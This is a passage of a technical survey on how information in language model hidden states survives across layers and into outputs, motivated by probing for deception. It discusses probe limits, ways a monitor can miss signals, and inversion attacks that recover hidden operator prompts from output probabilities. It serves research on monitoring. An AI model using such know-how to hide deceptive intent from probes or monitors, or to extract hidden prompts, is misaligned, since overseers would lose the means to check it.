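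Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, predicted each token's next state from that token's current state alone, in small models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With linear maps fitted separately to groups of similar states, the average error was 41 percent of the length of the true vector. It ranged from 18 percent for the transitions easiest to predict to 62 percent for the hardest.

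The unpredictable part of the state often affected the output. When Yoo replaced the true state with the predicted one and ran the remaining layers, larger prediction errors tended to cause larger changes in the output in most models.

These studies show that later states are largely built from earlier ones, but they don't show how much information was lost. If a layer receives two numbers and outputs only the first, the earlier state predicts the output perfectly even though the second number is lost. Measuring loss requires predicting the earlier state from the later one, as Spiridonov and colleagues did for image classifiers, but even that reveals little about whether a single yes-or-no signal survives.

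### A toy model of gain and noise

A simple calculation shows how much depends on whether a difference keeps its size. Suppose that one number carries the signal and starts at 20 for deceptive prompts and −20 for honest ones, a separation of 40. Each of 80 layers multiplies the number by a gain g and adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1:

xₖ = g · xₖ₋₁ + zₖ

After 80 layers, the separation is 40g⁸⁰ and the accumulated noise has variance 1 + g² + g⁴ + … + g¹⁵⁸. The best possible accuracy is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below half the separation divided by the noise's standard deviation.

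| Gain per layer | Final separation | Standard deviation of noise | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 8.9 | 98.7% |
| 0.99 | 17.9 | 6.3 | 92.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.66 | 3.2 | 54.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 2.3 | 50.1% |

A gain of 1 represents a skip path that copies the number exactly while each layer adds something unrelated. A gain of 0.9 can come from a network with no skip path in which each layer passes on 90 percent of its input, or from a network with a skip path in which each layer adds −0.1 times the number it receives.

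The percentages from this toy model are not predictions about any language model. The layers of a trained model add almost no random noise, so the noise in the calculation stands for other content that later layers write to the same place. That content depends on the text, so a probe that reads the whole vector might be able to subtract it. Without any noise, even a separation of 0.009 would allow perfect accuracy. Real layers can also copy or amplify a signal.

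### Residual designs that mix several streams

Some recent models have several residual streams at each position, usually four, instead of one. In these designs, called hyper-connections, each layer reads a combination of the streams and writes its output back to them in varying amounts. A small matrix H also mixes the streams on the skip path itself:

new streams = H · old streams + layer output, distributed over the streams

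If H is unrestricted, signals can grow or shrink without limit as the number of layers grows. *mHC* (Xie et al., 2025) therefore requires H to be doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are nonnegative and every row and column sums to 1. The language model DeepSeek-V4 uses this design.

Multiplying by a doubly stochastic matrix also averages, but over streams instead of tokens. Suppose there are two streams and H has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). If both streams hold 1, they still hold 1 after mixing. If they hold 1 and −1, they become 0.8 and −0.8. This mixing preserves the mean of the streams and shrinks the differences between them.

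Li, Sha and Yang (2026), in *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, prove that the mean of the streams passes through the skip path with a gain of 1. With n streams, each mixing step shrinks the differences between streams to at most 1 − nδ times their previous size, where δ is the smallest entry of the mixing matrix H. With four streams and a smallest entry of 0.02, this factor is 0.92, so the differences fall to at most about 37 percent of their original size after 12 steps and about 8 percent after 30.

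Several groups have measured this contraction in trained models. Xie and colleagues multiplied the mixing matrices over 30, 60 and 90 layers. Li and colleagues report that all entries of these products lay between about 0.17 and 0.35. Complete averaging would make every entry 0.25. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *oHC*, multiplied the matrices of 24 successive steps and found that the most strongly affected difference shrank to 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its original size. A 16-bit format could not preserve such a small remainder when it is added to a mean of ordinary size.

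Contraction is not always this strong. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Liu, Zhang and Li, 2026) found that learned mixing matrices stayed close to the identity matrix, which leaves streams unmixed. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters and 43 layers. Most mixing took place in the first 22 layers, and the later matrices were close to the identity. Replacing the later matrices with the identity raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 1.9 percent, while replacing those in the first 22 layers raised it by 41 percent.

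The streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash also remained distinct. They are identical at the start, but from the second layer onward their average cosine similarity was 0.40, where 1 would mean they all pointed in the same direction. Mixing shrinks old differences between streams, but layers can create new ones by writing different amounts to different streams. Distinct streams therefore don't show that an early difference has survived, just as the small rollout coefficient of DINOv2-L did not show that its patches had become alike.

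*cmHC* (2026) directly measures the Dobrushin coefficient of the combined mixing matrix. Its method pulls every mixing matrix toward uniform averaging by an adjustable amount. With four streams, even the mild setting multiplies differences between them by at most 0.96 per step, so at most 14 percent can remain after 48 steps. In the experiments, this setting lowered the measured coefficient by about 0.5 compared with no added averaging, and a much stronger setting brought it close to 0.

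Strong averaging at every layer also made predictions worse in the 48-step models. Applying mild averaging to only the first two steps gave the best overall results.

Researchers disagree about whether contraction is a drawback. Dandachi and Diggs-Galligan (2026), in *go-mHC*, count it as an advantage because it lets distant layers learn their mixing matrices more independently. Guo and colleagues replace averaging with rotations, which mix the streams without shrinking any difference. In their tests, both rotations and keeping the streams separate performed better than doubly stochastic matrices.

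*Depth Memory* (2026) treats the streams as a memory that combines the outputs of earlier layers without storing each one separately. It places them in the same framework as attention residuals, which let a layer attend to the outputs of earlier layers. If a late layer can read an early output directly, that output does not have to survive repeated mixing. The data processing inequality applies to such a model only if each stage of the chain includes all stored outputs that later layers can still read.

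Having multiple streams also affects which activations a probe should read. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream. A probe that reads only the mean of four streams cannot detect a signal stored entirely in their differences. For example, if one stream holds 1 for deception and −1 for honesty, and another holds the opposite, the two values cancel in the mean. A probe that reads the streams separately can recover the signal for as long as the difference survives.

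## Why a probe's accuracy can rise or fall with depth

Even if a signal survives to the last layer, it may be much easier for probes to read at some layers than at others. In Alain and Bengio's image classifiers, linear probes became more accurate with depth although the layers added no information. One reason is that an image classifier ends in a linear step, so training pushes the earlier layers to separate the classes. But untrained layers can help too. In a small handwritten-digit network whose weights were all random, probe error fell from 8 percent to 2 percent, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU.

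### Usable information

Mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn from a hidden state. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define a version for observers who can use only a limited set of predictors, V. Each predictor f takes a hidden state x and assigns a probability f(s | x) to every possible value s of the signal. The uncertainty that remains is the average log loss of the best predictor in the set:

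H_V(S | X) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(S | X)]

Let H_V(S) be the same minimum for predictors that ignore the hidden state. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information, and the data processing inequality applies. If V contains only linear probes, usable information is the number of bits the best linear probe can extract. For a balanced yes-or-no signal, a probe that always assigns 50 percent probability to each answer extracts nothing, and one that is always certain and correct extracts the full bit.

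Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The encrypted text determines the original, so both carry the same mutual information about any topic, but a program that classifies ordinary text can extract almost nothing until someone decrypts the message. They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more accurately says there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use.

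A linear probe's accuracy can rise with depth only through a nonlinear step or information from another position. If a layer only multiplies a hidden state by a matrix, any linear probe on its output is equivalent to some linear probe on its input, so the layer cannot raise the best accuracy a linear probe can reach. This fits the large improvement at the first ReLU in the untrained network.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. For linear predictors of bounded size, Xu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the estimation error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of labeled examples, so using four times as many examples halves the limit.

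### One bit that a linear probe can and cannot read

Suppose a model replies to statements that it can correctly classify as true or false. Let a be 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let b be 1 if the model affirms the statement and −1 if it denies it. The reply is deceptive when a and b differ, so deception is the exclusive-or of a and b. Assume all four combinations of a and b are equally likely.

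| Statement | Reply | a | b | ab | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Affirms | 1 | 1 | 1 | Honest |
| True | Denies | 1 | −1 | −1 | Deceptive |
| False | Affirms | −1 | 1 | −1 | Deceptive |
| False | Denies | −1 | −1 | 1 | Honest |

An early layer holds only a and b, which together determine the signal, so the layer carries one full bit of information about it. A linear probe computes a score w₁a + w₂b + c, which averages c over the two honest cases and c over the two deceptive ones. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit such a probe, does best by setting both weights to 0 and giving every case a probability of 50 percent. Its accuracy is then 50 percent, and the linear usable information is zero. A line chosen by hand could classify three of the four cases correctly, but every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

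The next layer writes the product ab into a third, empty number in the residual stream. A feed-forward network needs only two ReLU units for this, because for these values

ab = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1

The product is 1 for honest replies and −1 for deceptive ones, so a linear probe now reaches 100 percent accuracy. The mutual information is one bit at both layers.

Now suppose that a later layer subtracts ab from the third number. The linear probe falls back to 50 percent, even though a and b are still there and a probe with two ReLU units would recover the signal perfectly. A researcher who saw only the drop might wrongly conclude that the layer had destroyed the signal. The layers of Llama 3.1 70B that write against the residual stream could have this kind of effect.

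### How the number of labels changes the result

Usable information assumes that the researcher has found the best predictor in V, which in general takes unlimited labels. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, instead consider a learner who starts with prior beliefs and updates them on N labeled examples:

I_θ(X → S | N labels) = H_θ(S | N labels) − H_θ(S | X, N labels)

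The two terms on the right are the learner's average log loss on new examples, first without and then with access to the hidden state. This Bayesian mutual information can be negative, because a learner with few labels may find patterns in the hidden states that do not hold for new examples. In tests on grammatical labels, when labels were very scarce, predictions from BERT's large vectors were worse than those from a simple categorical distribution.

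The DPI does not hold for this quantity either. Under some technical conditions, the quantity approaches the usable information for the learner's set of predictors as N grows. If that set includes the true distribution, this limit is the ordinary mutual information.

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, calculate how much processing can help when labels are limited. In their model, the two classes form Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centered at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. The classifier estimates each center from N labeled examples and assigns a new point to the nearer one. With r = ‖μ‖²/σ², its error is approximately

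Q(√r / √(1 + (1 + d/2r)/N + d/(4rN²)))

where Q(x) is again the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds x. No processing can improve a classifier that knows the true centers. But for any finite N, reducing the data to k dimensions that still contain μ replaces d with k in the formula, which lowers the error. The following accuracies are for r = 4.

| Labels per class | 4,096 dimensions | 64 dimensions |
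|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.0% | 97.2% |
| 1,000 | 94.8% | 97.7% |
| 10,000 | 97.4% | 97.7% |

With unlimited labels, both would reach 97.7 percent. A layer that removes irrelevant variation can therefore make a probe more accurate even if it also removes a little of the signal, while a layer that adds unrelated content can make it less accurate. Turgeman and Tirer also show that a suitable reduction can be learned from unlabeled data.

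### Accuracy by layer in language models

For *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) wrote 300 factual queries about financial, medical and transport rules, each with one correct and one incorrect single-token continuation. Marín appended each continuation to its query and fitted linear probes at every layer to tell the correct runs from the incorrect ones. In six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, probe accuracy rose from chance at the input to a peak at 21 to 52 percent of the model's depth, then fell by 0.07 to 0.12 toward the final layer. Peak accuracy was 0.74 in Llama 3.2 1B and 0.85 in LLaMA-2 13B.

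The fall in accuracy does not show that later layers lost the distinction. The label depends only on the query and the appended token, and in exact arithmetic the hidden state at that token determines both. Each probe had only about 480 training examples for vectors of 2,048 to 5,120 numbers, so probes on later layers may need more labeled examples. Marín's test also used answers supplied to the models, so accuracy may change differently with depth for answers they generate themselves.

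Probe accuracy can fall with depth for one property and stay steady for another in the same model. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models for a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In English, the accuracy of linear probes for inflection stayed near 0.9 to 1.0 at all depths. Accuracy for the base form started at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell with depth, most steeply in models such as BERT. In Turkish, accuracy for the base form fell from 0.95 to 0.25.

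Rare words caused most of the errors. At the input, every occurrence of a word has nearly the same vector, so a probe can learn the word from a single example. Deeper in the model, the vector also reflects the context, and the probe needs more examples of each word. Too few labeled examples could therefore explain part of the decline in accuracy. Accuracy also depends on which vector the probe reads. In the middle layers, probes for the base form scored about 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream but only about 0.2 to 0.4 on the outputs of attention.

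Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that a probe's accuracy can fall and then recover in deeper layers. They fitted linear probes to identify the token at each position in several models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to a low around the middle, partly recovered, and fell again near the end.

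Positions before a token hold only what the preceding text suggests about it. If a probe at the token's own position recovers the token in a later layer more accurately than context alone would allow, the middle layers must still have held that information at that position. A linear probe that failed in the middle layers would therefore have failed even though the information was present.

### Token erasure

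In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) reported what looks like a more abrupt loss. They trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify, from a single hidden state, the token at that position and its neighbors. At the last token of a multi-token name or word, accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the probes could no longer identify "Star" or even "Wars". Other tokens in the same texts did not show this pattern.

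Feucht and colleagues call this erasure, and suggest that the model is replacing the separate tokens with a representation of the whole name or word. If so, the original tokens can still be inferred from that representation, but a probe has to learn the connection separately for each name. The probes were trained on 428,000 tokens of text, in which many of the names probably appeared rarely or not at all. Feucht and colleagues found no sign that imbalances in the training data caused the effect, but they did not test nonlinear probes.

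*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) provides evidence that the earlier token still affects the last one. Busigin and Pinter took words that Llama-2-7b normally reads as one token and split them into two. At layer 30 of 32, the hidden state at the end of "po" + "or" had a cosine similarity of 0.91 to the state for "poor" as a single token. For "err" + "or", the similarity to "error" was only 0.48.

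Busigin and Pinter then replaced the output of layer-1 attention at the second token in "err" + "or" with the output from "po" + "or", and the state at layer 30 became similar to that of "poor". Across 6,409 pairs of words with the same ending, this replacement closed 53 percent of the gap on average. The pairs differed only in their first token, so information about that token had reached the last position and still affected its state near the end of the model. The first feed-forward networks to receive this information combined it with the second token to form the whole word.

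The experiment shows how a token can become hard for a linear probe to identify while the model continues to use it. It does not show that every name in the earlier study left a recoverable trace, because it covers only words that also exist as single tokens, and the pieces of some of these words, like "error", did not combine well.

Accuracy can also drop near the end of a model because the model shifts from storing the text to predicting what follows. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) compares a standard 12-layer transformer with designs that use separate streams for the record of the text and the prediction of the next token. In the standard model, the typical probability that a linear probe assigned to the previous token fell from 12 percent at layer 10 to 2 percent at layer 12. In one of the separated designs, it was still 13 percent at the last layer of the record, while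 probes on the prediction stream became worse at identifying the previous token and better at identifying the next one. The late drop in the standard model therefore probably reflects the shift from storage to prediction.

### Checks for a failed probe

A probe may fail because the layer has lost the signal, because the signal is in a form that this type of probe cannot read, or because the probe has not learned to read it from the available labels.

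| Check | What one result would show | What the opposite result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a stronger probe | If it succeeds, the weaker probe was missing information | If it fails, another type of probe might work |
| Add labels | If accuracy keeps rising, the probe had not finished learning | If accuracy levels off, the signal may be unreadable or lost |
| Fit the same probe to random labels | If it learns them, the probe can memorize inputs | If it cannot, the states may still hold the signal |
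| Read another position | If it succeeds, the layer still holds the signal | If it fails, the signal may be spread over several positions |
| Compare the signal with rounding errors | If its effect is much larger, rounding has not erased it | If its effect is smaller, other positions may still hold it |

A stronger probe's success is most informative when the probe is much more accurate than a weaker one. Li and Subramani conclude that models encode a word's base form less linearly in deeper layers, but their nonlinear probes were only slightly more accurate than their linear ones. A shortage of labels therefore remains a plausible explanation for their result.

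A probe's failure is harder to interpret. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) tests small transformers on arithmetic, using linear, nonlinear and circular probes at the position just before the answer. Circular probes assume that a model represents digits as points on a circle. In one configuration, they could not recover the answer's digits even though the models performed the task well. *Refit the Probe* (2026) cites a related result, in which a signal was altered so that one nonlinear probe could not recover it, but another still could. Failed probes therefore cannot prove that a signal is gone, however many are tried.

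A strong probe may also succeed for the wrong reason. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a sufficiently powerful probe with enough labels can learn any task from states that preserve the input. The paper therefore trains probes on a control task, in which each word is given a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can predict these labels only by memorizing the one given to each word.

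They tested this on ELMo, an early language model. The difference between the real and control accuracies is called selectivity.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe's extra capacity improved accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points but made memorizing much easier. Control tasks can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do better on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there. A small drop in accuracy with depth can therefore mean that memorizing has become harder.

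Pimentel and colleagues object to control tasks because random labels do not resemble real language and the ideal probe for such a task is a pure memorizer. Low selectivity is also hard to interpret when the real task requires memorizing. In the models Li and Subramani tested, selectivity was close to zero for a word's base form and 0.4 to 0.6 for its inflection. But linking words to their base forms is largely memorization, as the control task is.

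Recent studies use controls tailored to the shortcut a probe might be taking. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a chain of thought into another run will recover the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

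*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tests probes only on inputs outside their training data. It counts a task as decodable if the correct label is among the probe's top ten guesses at least 10 percent of the time and this rate is at least 5 percentage points higher than with random labels.

A probe that fails at one token may work at a later one, because the activations there can include information from more of the context. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026), linear probe accuracy rose steadily across the first four token positions tested, on all four tasks and at all four layers. If a model forms an intention during its reasoning, recovering it at a later position would not show that it was present at an earlier one.

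To check whether rounding has erased a signal, researchers can compare prompts that differ only in that signal, such as an instruction to be honest or deceptive. They can run each prompt several times while changing how the processor groups its calculations, which varies the rounding error. If the stored states differ much more between the honest and deceptive prompts than between runs of the same prompt, rounding has not erased the signal for those prompts. If the two prompts produce identical states at some position, the signal is gone from that position, though perhaps not from others.

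Another version adds noise of this size to the hidden states before fitting the probe. If accuracy drops sharply, the probe depends on differences too fine for the running model to reproduce reliably. The noise should scale with the size of each number, because rounding errors do. Li and Subramani found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and neighboring bfloat16 numbers of that size are 32 apart. In Llama-3-8B, the largest values were about 30 to 40, and the gap around 30 is 0.125. Adding the same amount of noise to every number could therefore obscure a signal that ordinary rounding would preserve.

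These checks compare probes on the same data. If the data also change, a lower score may only mean that the new inputs reveal less about the signal. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares a probe's score with a floor, the score simple features of the input can reach, and a ceiling, the score the full input allows. In one experiment on combining the results of several studies, a probe explained 64 percent of the variance in its target on familiar data but only 40 percent on new data. The ceiling fell from 82 to 47 percent, and the floor rose from 1 to 9 percent. The probe recovered 78 percent of the range between floor and ceiling on familiar data and 82 percent on new data, so the hidden states had not become less informative relative to what the input made available.

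### Predicting where a probe will work

Finding the best layer and position usually means fitting many probes. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) try to predict without labels where a signal is readable. They use the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in a hidden state would, on average, affect the final layer, and converts the state into word probabilities. For a signal such as direction of movement, they choose related words like "left" and "up" and add the probabilities the lens assigns to them. They call the logarithm of this sum "loudness".

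They tested the method on two models that reason about moves through simple grids. To find out which move a model favored at a given point, they cut off its reasoning there and made it answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained on random positions predicted this move with 0.75 accuracy at the loudest positions and 0.66 at random ones (chance is 0.25). The relationship between loudness and accuracy remained after they removed direction words and the tokens next to them. The loudness of words for an unrelated signal did not predict accuracy.

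The choice of position mattered more than the choice of layer. For probes trained on the loudest positions in GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20. At every layer tested, accuracy was 0.12 to 0.16 higher at loud positions than at random ones. The linear probe scored 0.800 at the loudest layer, 15, and 0.818 at the best layer, 17. Choosing the loudest layer was therefore not clearly better than choosing one near the middle.

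The lens could locate the information but not decode it. When Dimofte and colleagues used the lens alone to predict the move at the loudest layer, it scored 0.27 in GPT-OSS-20B, close to chance. Nonlinear probes scored higher than linear ones in both models, at 0.86 against 0.80 in GPT-OSS-20B and 0.63 against 0.51 in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

The method has so far worked for only one signal in one environment. A second test, on the grid's layout, was inconclusive because the probes could read very little of it. Applying the method to deception would require a list of words that the model becomes more likely to use when it intends to deceive. If the model hides that intention without making those words more likely, loudness could be low even where a probe would succeed.

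## What is lost between hidden states and the written answer

A failed probe on a late layer rarely shows that the layer has lost a signal. But the step from the last hidden state to the written answer does lose information, because an answer can hold far less information than a hidden state.

### How much a token can carry

A model computes its scores for the next token, called logits, by rescaling its last hidden state and multiplying it by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities before picking a token.

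Little information needs to be lost before the model picks a token. A model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens computes all its logits from those 4,096 numbers, so the logits have at most 4,096 independent directions of variation. Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use this fact to compress the full list of probabilities without loss. From the probabilities at several successive tokens, they recover prompts that the model's operator had hidden. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) had already shown that the probabilities for a single next token reveal a surprising amount about the text before it.

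The chosen token carries at most about 17 bits, far fewer than the 65,536 that such a hidden state can hold in bfloat16. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which all the signals behind it have to share. For two independent signals S₁ and S₂,

I(S₁; answer) + I(S₂; answer) ≤ 1

If an answer always reveals a fair coin flip, it therefore reveals nothing about any independent signal.

Random sampling can reduce the information much further. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.52 when it has a deceptive instruction and 0.48 when it has an honest one. Anyone who sees the exact probabilities can tell which instruction it has, which is one bit of information. One sampled answer carries only about 0.001 bits. Because sampling is random, repetition helps, and a majority vote over 2,500 independent answers to the same prompt would identify the instruction 97.7 percent of the time.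 *Language Model Inversion* uses repeated queries in a similar way to estimate next-token probabilities from text alone.

These limits apply to someone who reads the token, but not to the model itself. When the model computes its next token, it can still attend to the hidden states at every earlier position, so a signal in the prompt can reach later tokens without passing through the sampled one. If the model passed only its answer to a second model, the signal would have to pass through that answer. Longer answers can also carry more information, up to 1,700 bits in a hundred tokens, so capacity alone would not stop a long answer from revealing whether the model is deceptive.

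### Image questions with one-word answers

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (*What do your logits know?*, 2026) measured what information remains at several points as a model produces a one-word answer. The Apple researchers showed images to three models that accept both images and text: Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B. For each image, they asked whether a certain object was present, for example "Is there a blue sphere in the image?", and requested a one-word reply.

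Some images were photographs, and others were computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects that varied in color, shape, size and material. The researchers added blur or noise to many images, which often changed a model's answer from "yes" to "no". They then trained probes, mostly linear, to predict three kinds of facts: the type and strength of the noise, the properties of the object in the question, and the properties of other objects.

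The probes read one of the following:

- the hidden state from which the model produces its answer, at the best layer for each property
- tuned-lens projections, which use a fitted map at each layer to translate the hidden state into a prediction of the next token
- the final logits of the k tokens that scored highest anywhere in the training data, for several values of k

The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on the generated scenes. The first four columns show accuracy, averaged over the categories, and the last shows the average error in counting the other objects.

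| What the probe reads | Noise type | Color | Shape | Size | Counting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens values for "yes" and "no" at all layers | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 1.13 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| Top 70 or so logits | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1.27 |
| Top 550 or so logits | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
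| Baseline | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The hidden states predicted nearly every property well, including those unrelated to the question. An intermediate layer performed best, but the last layer was usually about as good, so most of the loss occurred after the last layer.

The color result proves that the written answer loses information. By Fano's inequality, identifying one of eight equally common colors with 0.85 accuracy requires at least 1.97 bits, but a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Even if the model used its answer as a code for the color, a reader could name the right color at most 25 percent of the time.

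The top two logits, which correspond to "yes" and "no", mainly reflected what affected the answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues write that these logits predict the noise with high accuracy, but in their results for the generated scenes, the logits explained only 22 to 23 percent of the variation in noise strength across the three models and identified the type of noise with an accuracy of 0.37 to 0.51. Two 16-bit numbers could in principle encode all the properties in the table, so the low scores do not prove that the other information was absent.

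Probes recovered much more from larger sets of logits. With about 70 logits, a probe identified the object's color as accurately as it did from the hidden state. Probes could also predict properties that the question had not mentioned, though less accurately than those it had mentioned. When the question about a photograph concerned something else, probes could not predict from the top two logits whether a person was present. With several hundred logits, they predicted this with an accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.94 from the hidden state.

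The tuned-lens values for "yes" and "no" provide two numbers per layer, which add up to about as many numbers as the set of 70 logits. In all three models, they predicted color less accurately than the logits did. A probe therefore does not always get more usable information from a model's hidden states than from a similar number of its final logits.

Many commercial services show users only the 20 highest logits for each query. The researchers simulated this by replacing every other logit with the lowest visible one. For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on color fell to between 0.37 and 0.48, depending on how many tokens the probe tracked, still well above chance. In tests on two properties, probes did better than chance after training on as few as 100 queries and improved little beyond around 5,000.

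### The state before the first token

In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) uses "collapse" to mean the conversion of a model's "intention state" into text. The intention state consists of the hidden states at the last position of the prompt, at a chosen set of layers, just before the model selects its first output token. Many states can lead to the same text, so the conversion can lose information. Vera does not claim that models have conscious intentions.

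The paper uses three measures of this state:

- **Entropy:** the uncertainty, in bits, of the model's distribution over the first token.
- **Effective dimensionality:** the number of directions in which the states vary substantially across examples. If λⱼ is the variance along direction j, it equals (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ².
- **Recoverability:** the AUROC of a linear probe that predicts from the state whether the model's final answer will be correct.

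Neither entropy nor effective dimensionality measures how much the state reveals about a particular signal. For a fixed prompt, entropy measures the randomness that sampling would add. Effective dimensionality could be high because of differences in wording unrelated to the model's answer.

Vera tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on 200 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks and ARC-Challenge. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. On grade-school math problems, the instruction to reason lowered the entropy of Mistral's first-token distribution from 2.39 to 0.37 bits and raised Llama's from 1.57 to 4.53. Accuracy rose from 11 to 50 percent for Mistral and from 19 to 79.5 percent for Llama, so better answers did not require a more concentrated distribution.

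When the models reasoned step by step, recoverability was reliably above chance in only three of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The probes had tens of thousands of input features but only about 120 training questions per combination. They fitted the training questions almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00, but often did little better than chance on new ones. In a robustness check, only one of the three combinations, Qwen on ARC-Challenge, remained reliably above chance.

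Vera emphasizes this case because Qwen's accuracy there fell from 81 to 52 percent when it reasoned step by step, even though the probe had an AUROC of 0.69. Vera interprets this as evidence that useful information existed internally but did not reliably reach the answer. However, a probe that predicts failure may only have learned to recognize difficult questions, rather than to find the correct answer in the hidden state.

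A direct test would compare what a probe can recover from the hidden state with what a reader can recover from the output. Vera proposes this test on models trained to give wrong answers despite knowing the right ones, but does not run it. Vera predicts that 20 to 50 percent more will be recoverable before the first token. The paper's results are consistent with a loss between state and text, but the capacity limits and the Apple study are much stronger evidence of it.

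### What a probe adds to the text and the weights

A written answer can omit nearly everything in the hidden states, but this does not mean that the hidden states contain something unavailable elsewhere. Let T be the full text up to some position, including any hidden instructions and reasoning, and let θ be the model's weights. The activations A up to that position are then a fixed function of the two:

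A = f(θ, T)

Someone who knows θ and T can compute A by running the model, apart from small rounding differences between runs. For any signal S whatsoever, this gives

I(S; A | T, θ) = 0

A probe adds no information beyond what the text and the weights together contain. This holds for every sense of "intention", including a goal that training put into the weights.

Pimentel and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about BERT. They argued that if a perfect probe can find only what the sentence already contains, researchers can learn about language from its success but not about BERT's representations. They suggested that researchers instead study how easy information is to extract.

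Activations can provide new information to someone who lacks the weights. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) points out that activations depend on the weights and can therefore reveal a tendency acquired in finetuning that the text does not show. For example, if two models with different goals give the same denial, their activations may still differ. A probe can also inform someone who sees only part of the text, such as an answer without the system prompt or the reasoning behind it.

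Denamganaï tested a case in which the text does not show whether a hint changed the model's answer. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no written reasoning. The prompts contained hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion that the answer was D. Some hints changed the model's answer, while others pointed to the answer it would have given anyway. In both cases, the transcript shows a hint followed by the hinted answer.

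A linear probe applied just before the answer could often tell whether the hint had changed that answer. On general-knowledge questions, its AUROC was 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma. Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, so a monitor could reach an AUROC of 0.82 on the Qwen prompts just by knowing the correct answers. To rule out this shortcut, Denamganaï looked separately at questions that Qwen got wrong without a hint. The probe's AUROC on those questions was 0.84, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.67 to 0.96 because there were few examples.

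A language model that read the transcripts did much worse. On items where every hint was wrong, it closed 17 percent of the gap between an uninformed score and a perfect one for Qwen, and 4 percent for Gemma. It lacked the weights, so it could not check how Qwen or Gemma would have answered without the hint. Denamganaï obtained the correct labels by running each model again without the hint. Anyone with the weights and the text could do the same, so the probe had more information than the transcript reader but not more than Denamganaï.

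Translating activations into English lost much of this information again. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words and another reconstructs the activation from the description. None of the 465 descriptions of Qwen's activations mentioned a hint. Monitors that read the descriptions closed at most 8 percent of the gap, although the probe could find the information in the activations.

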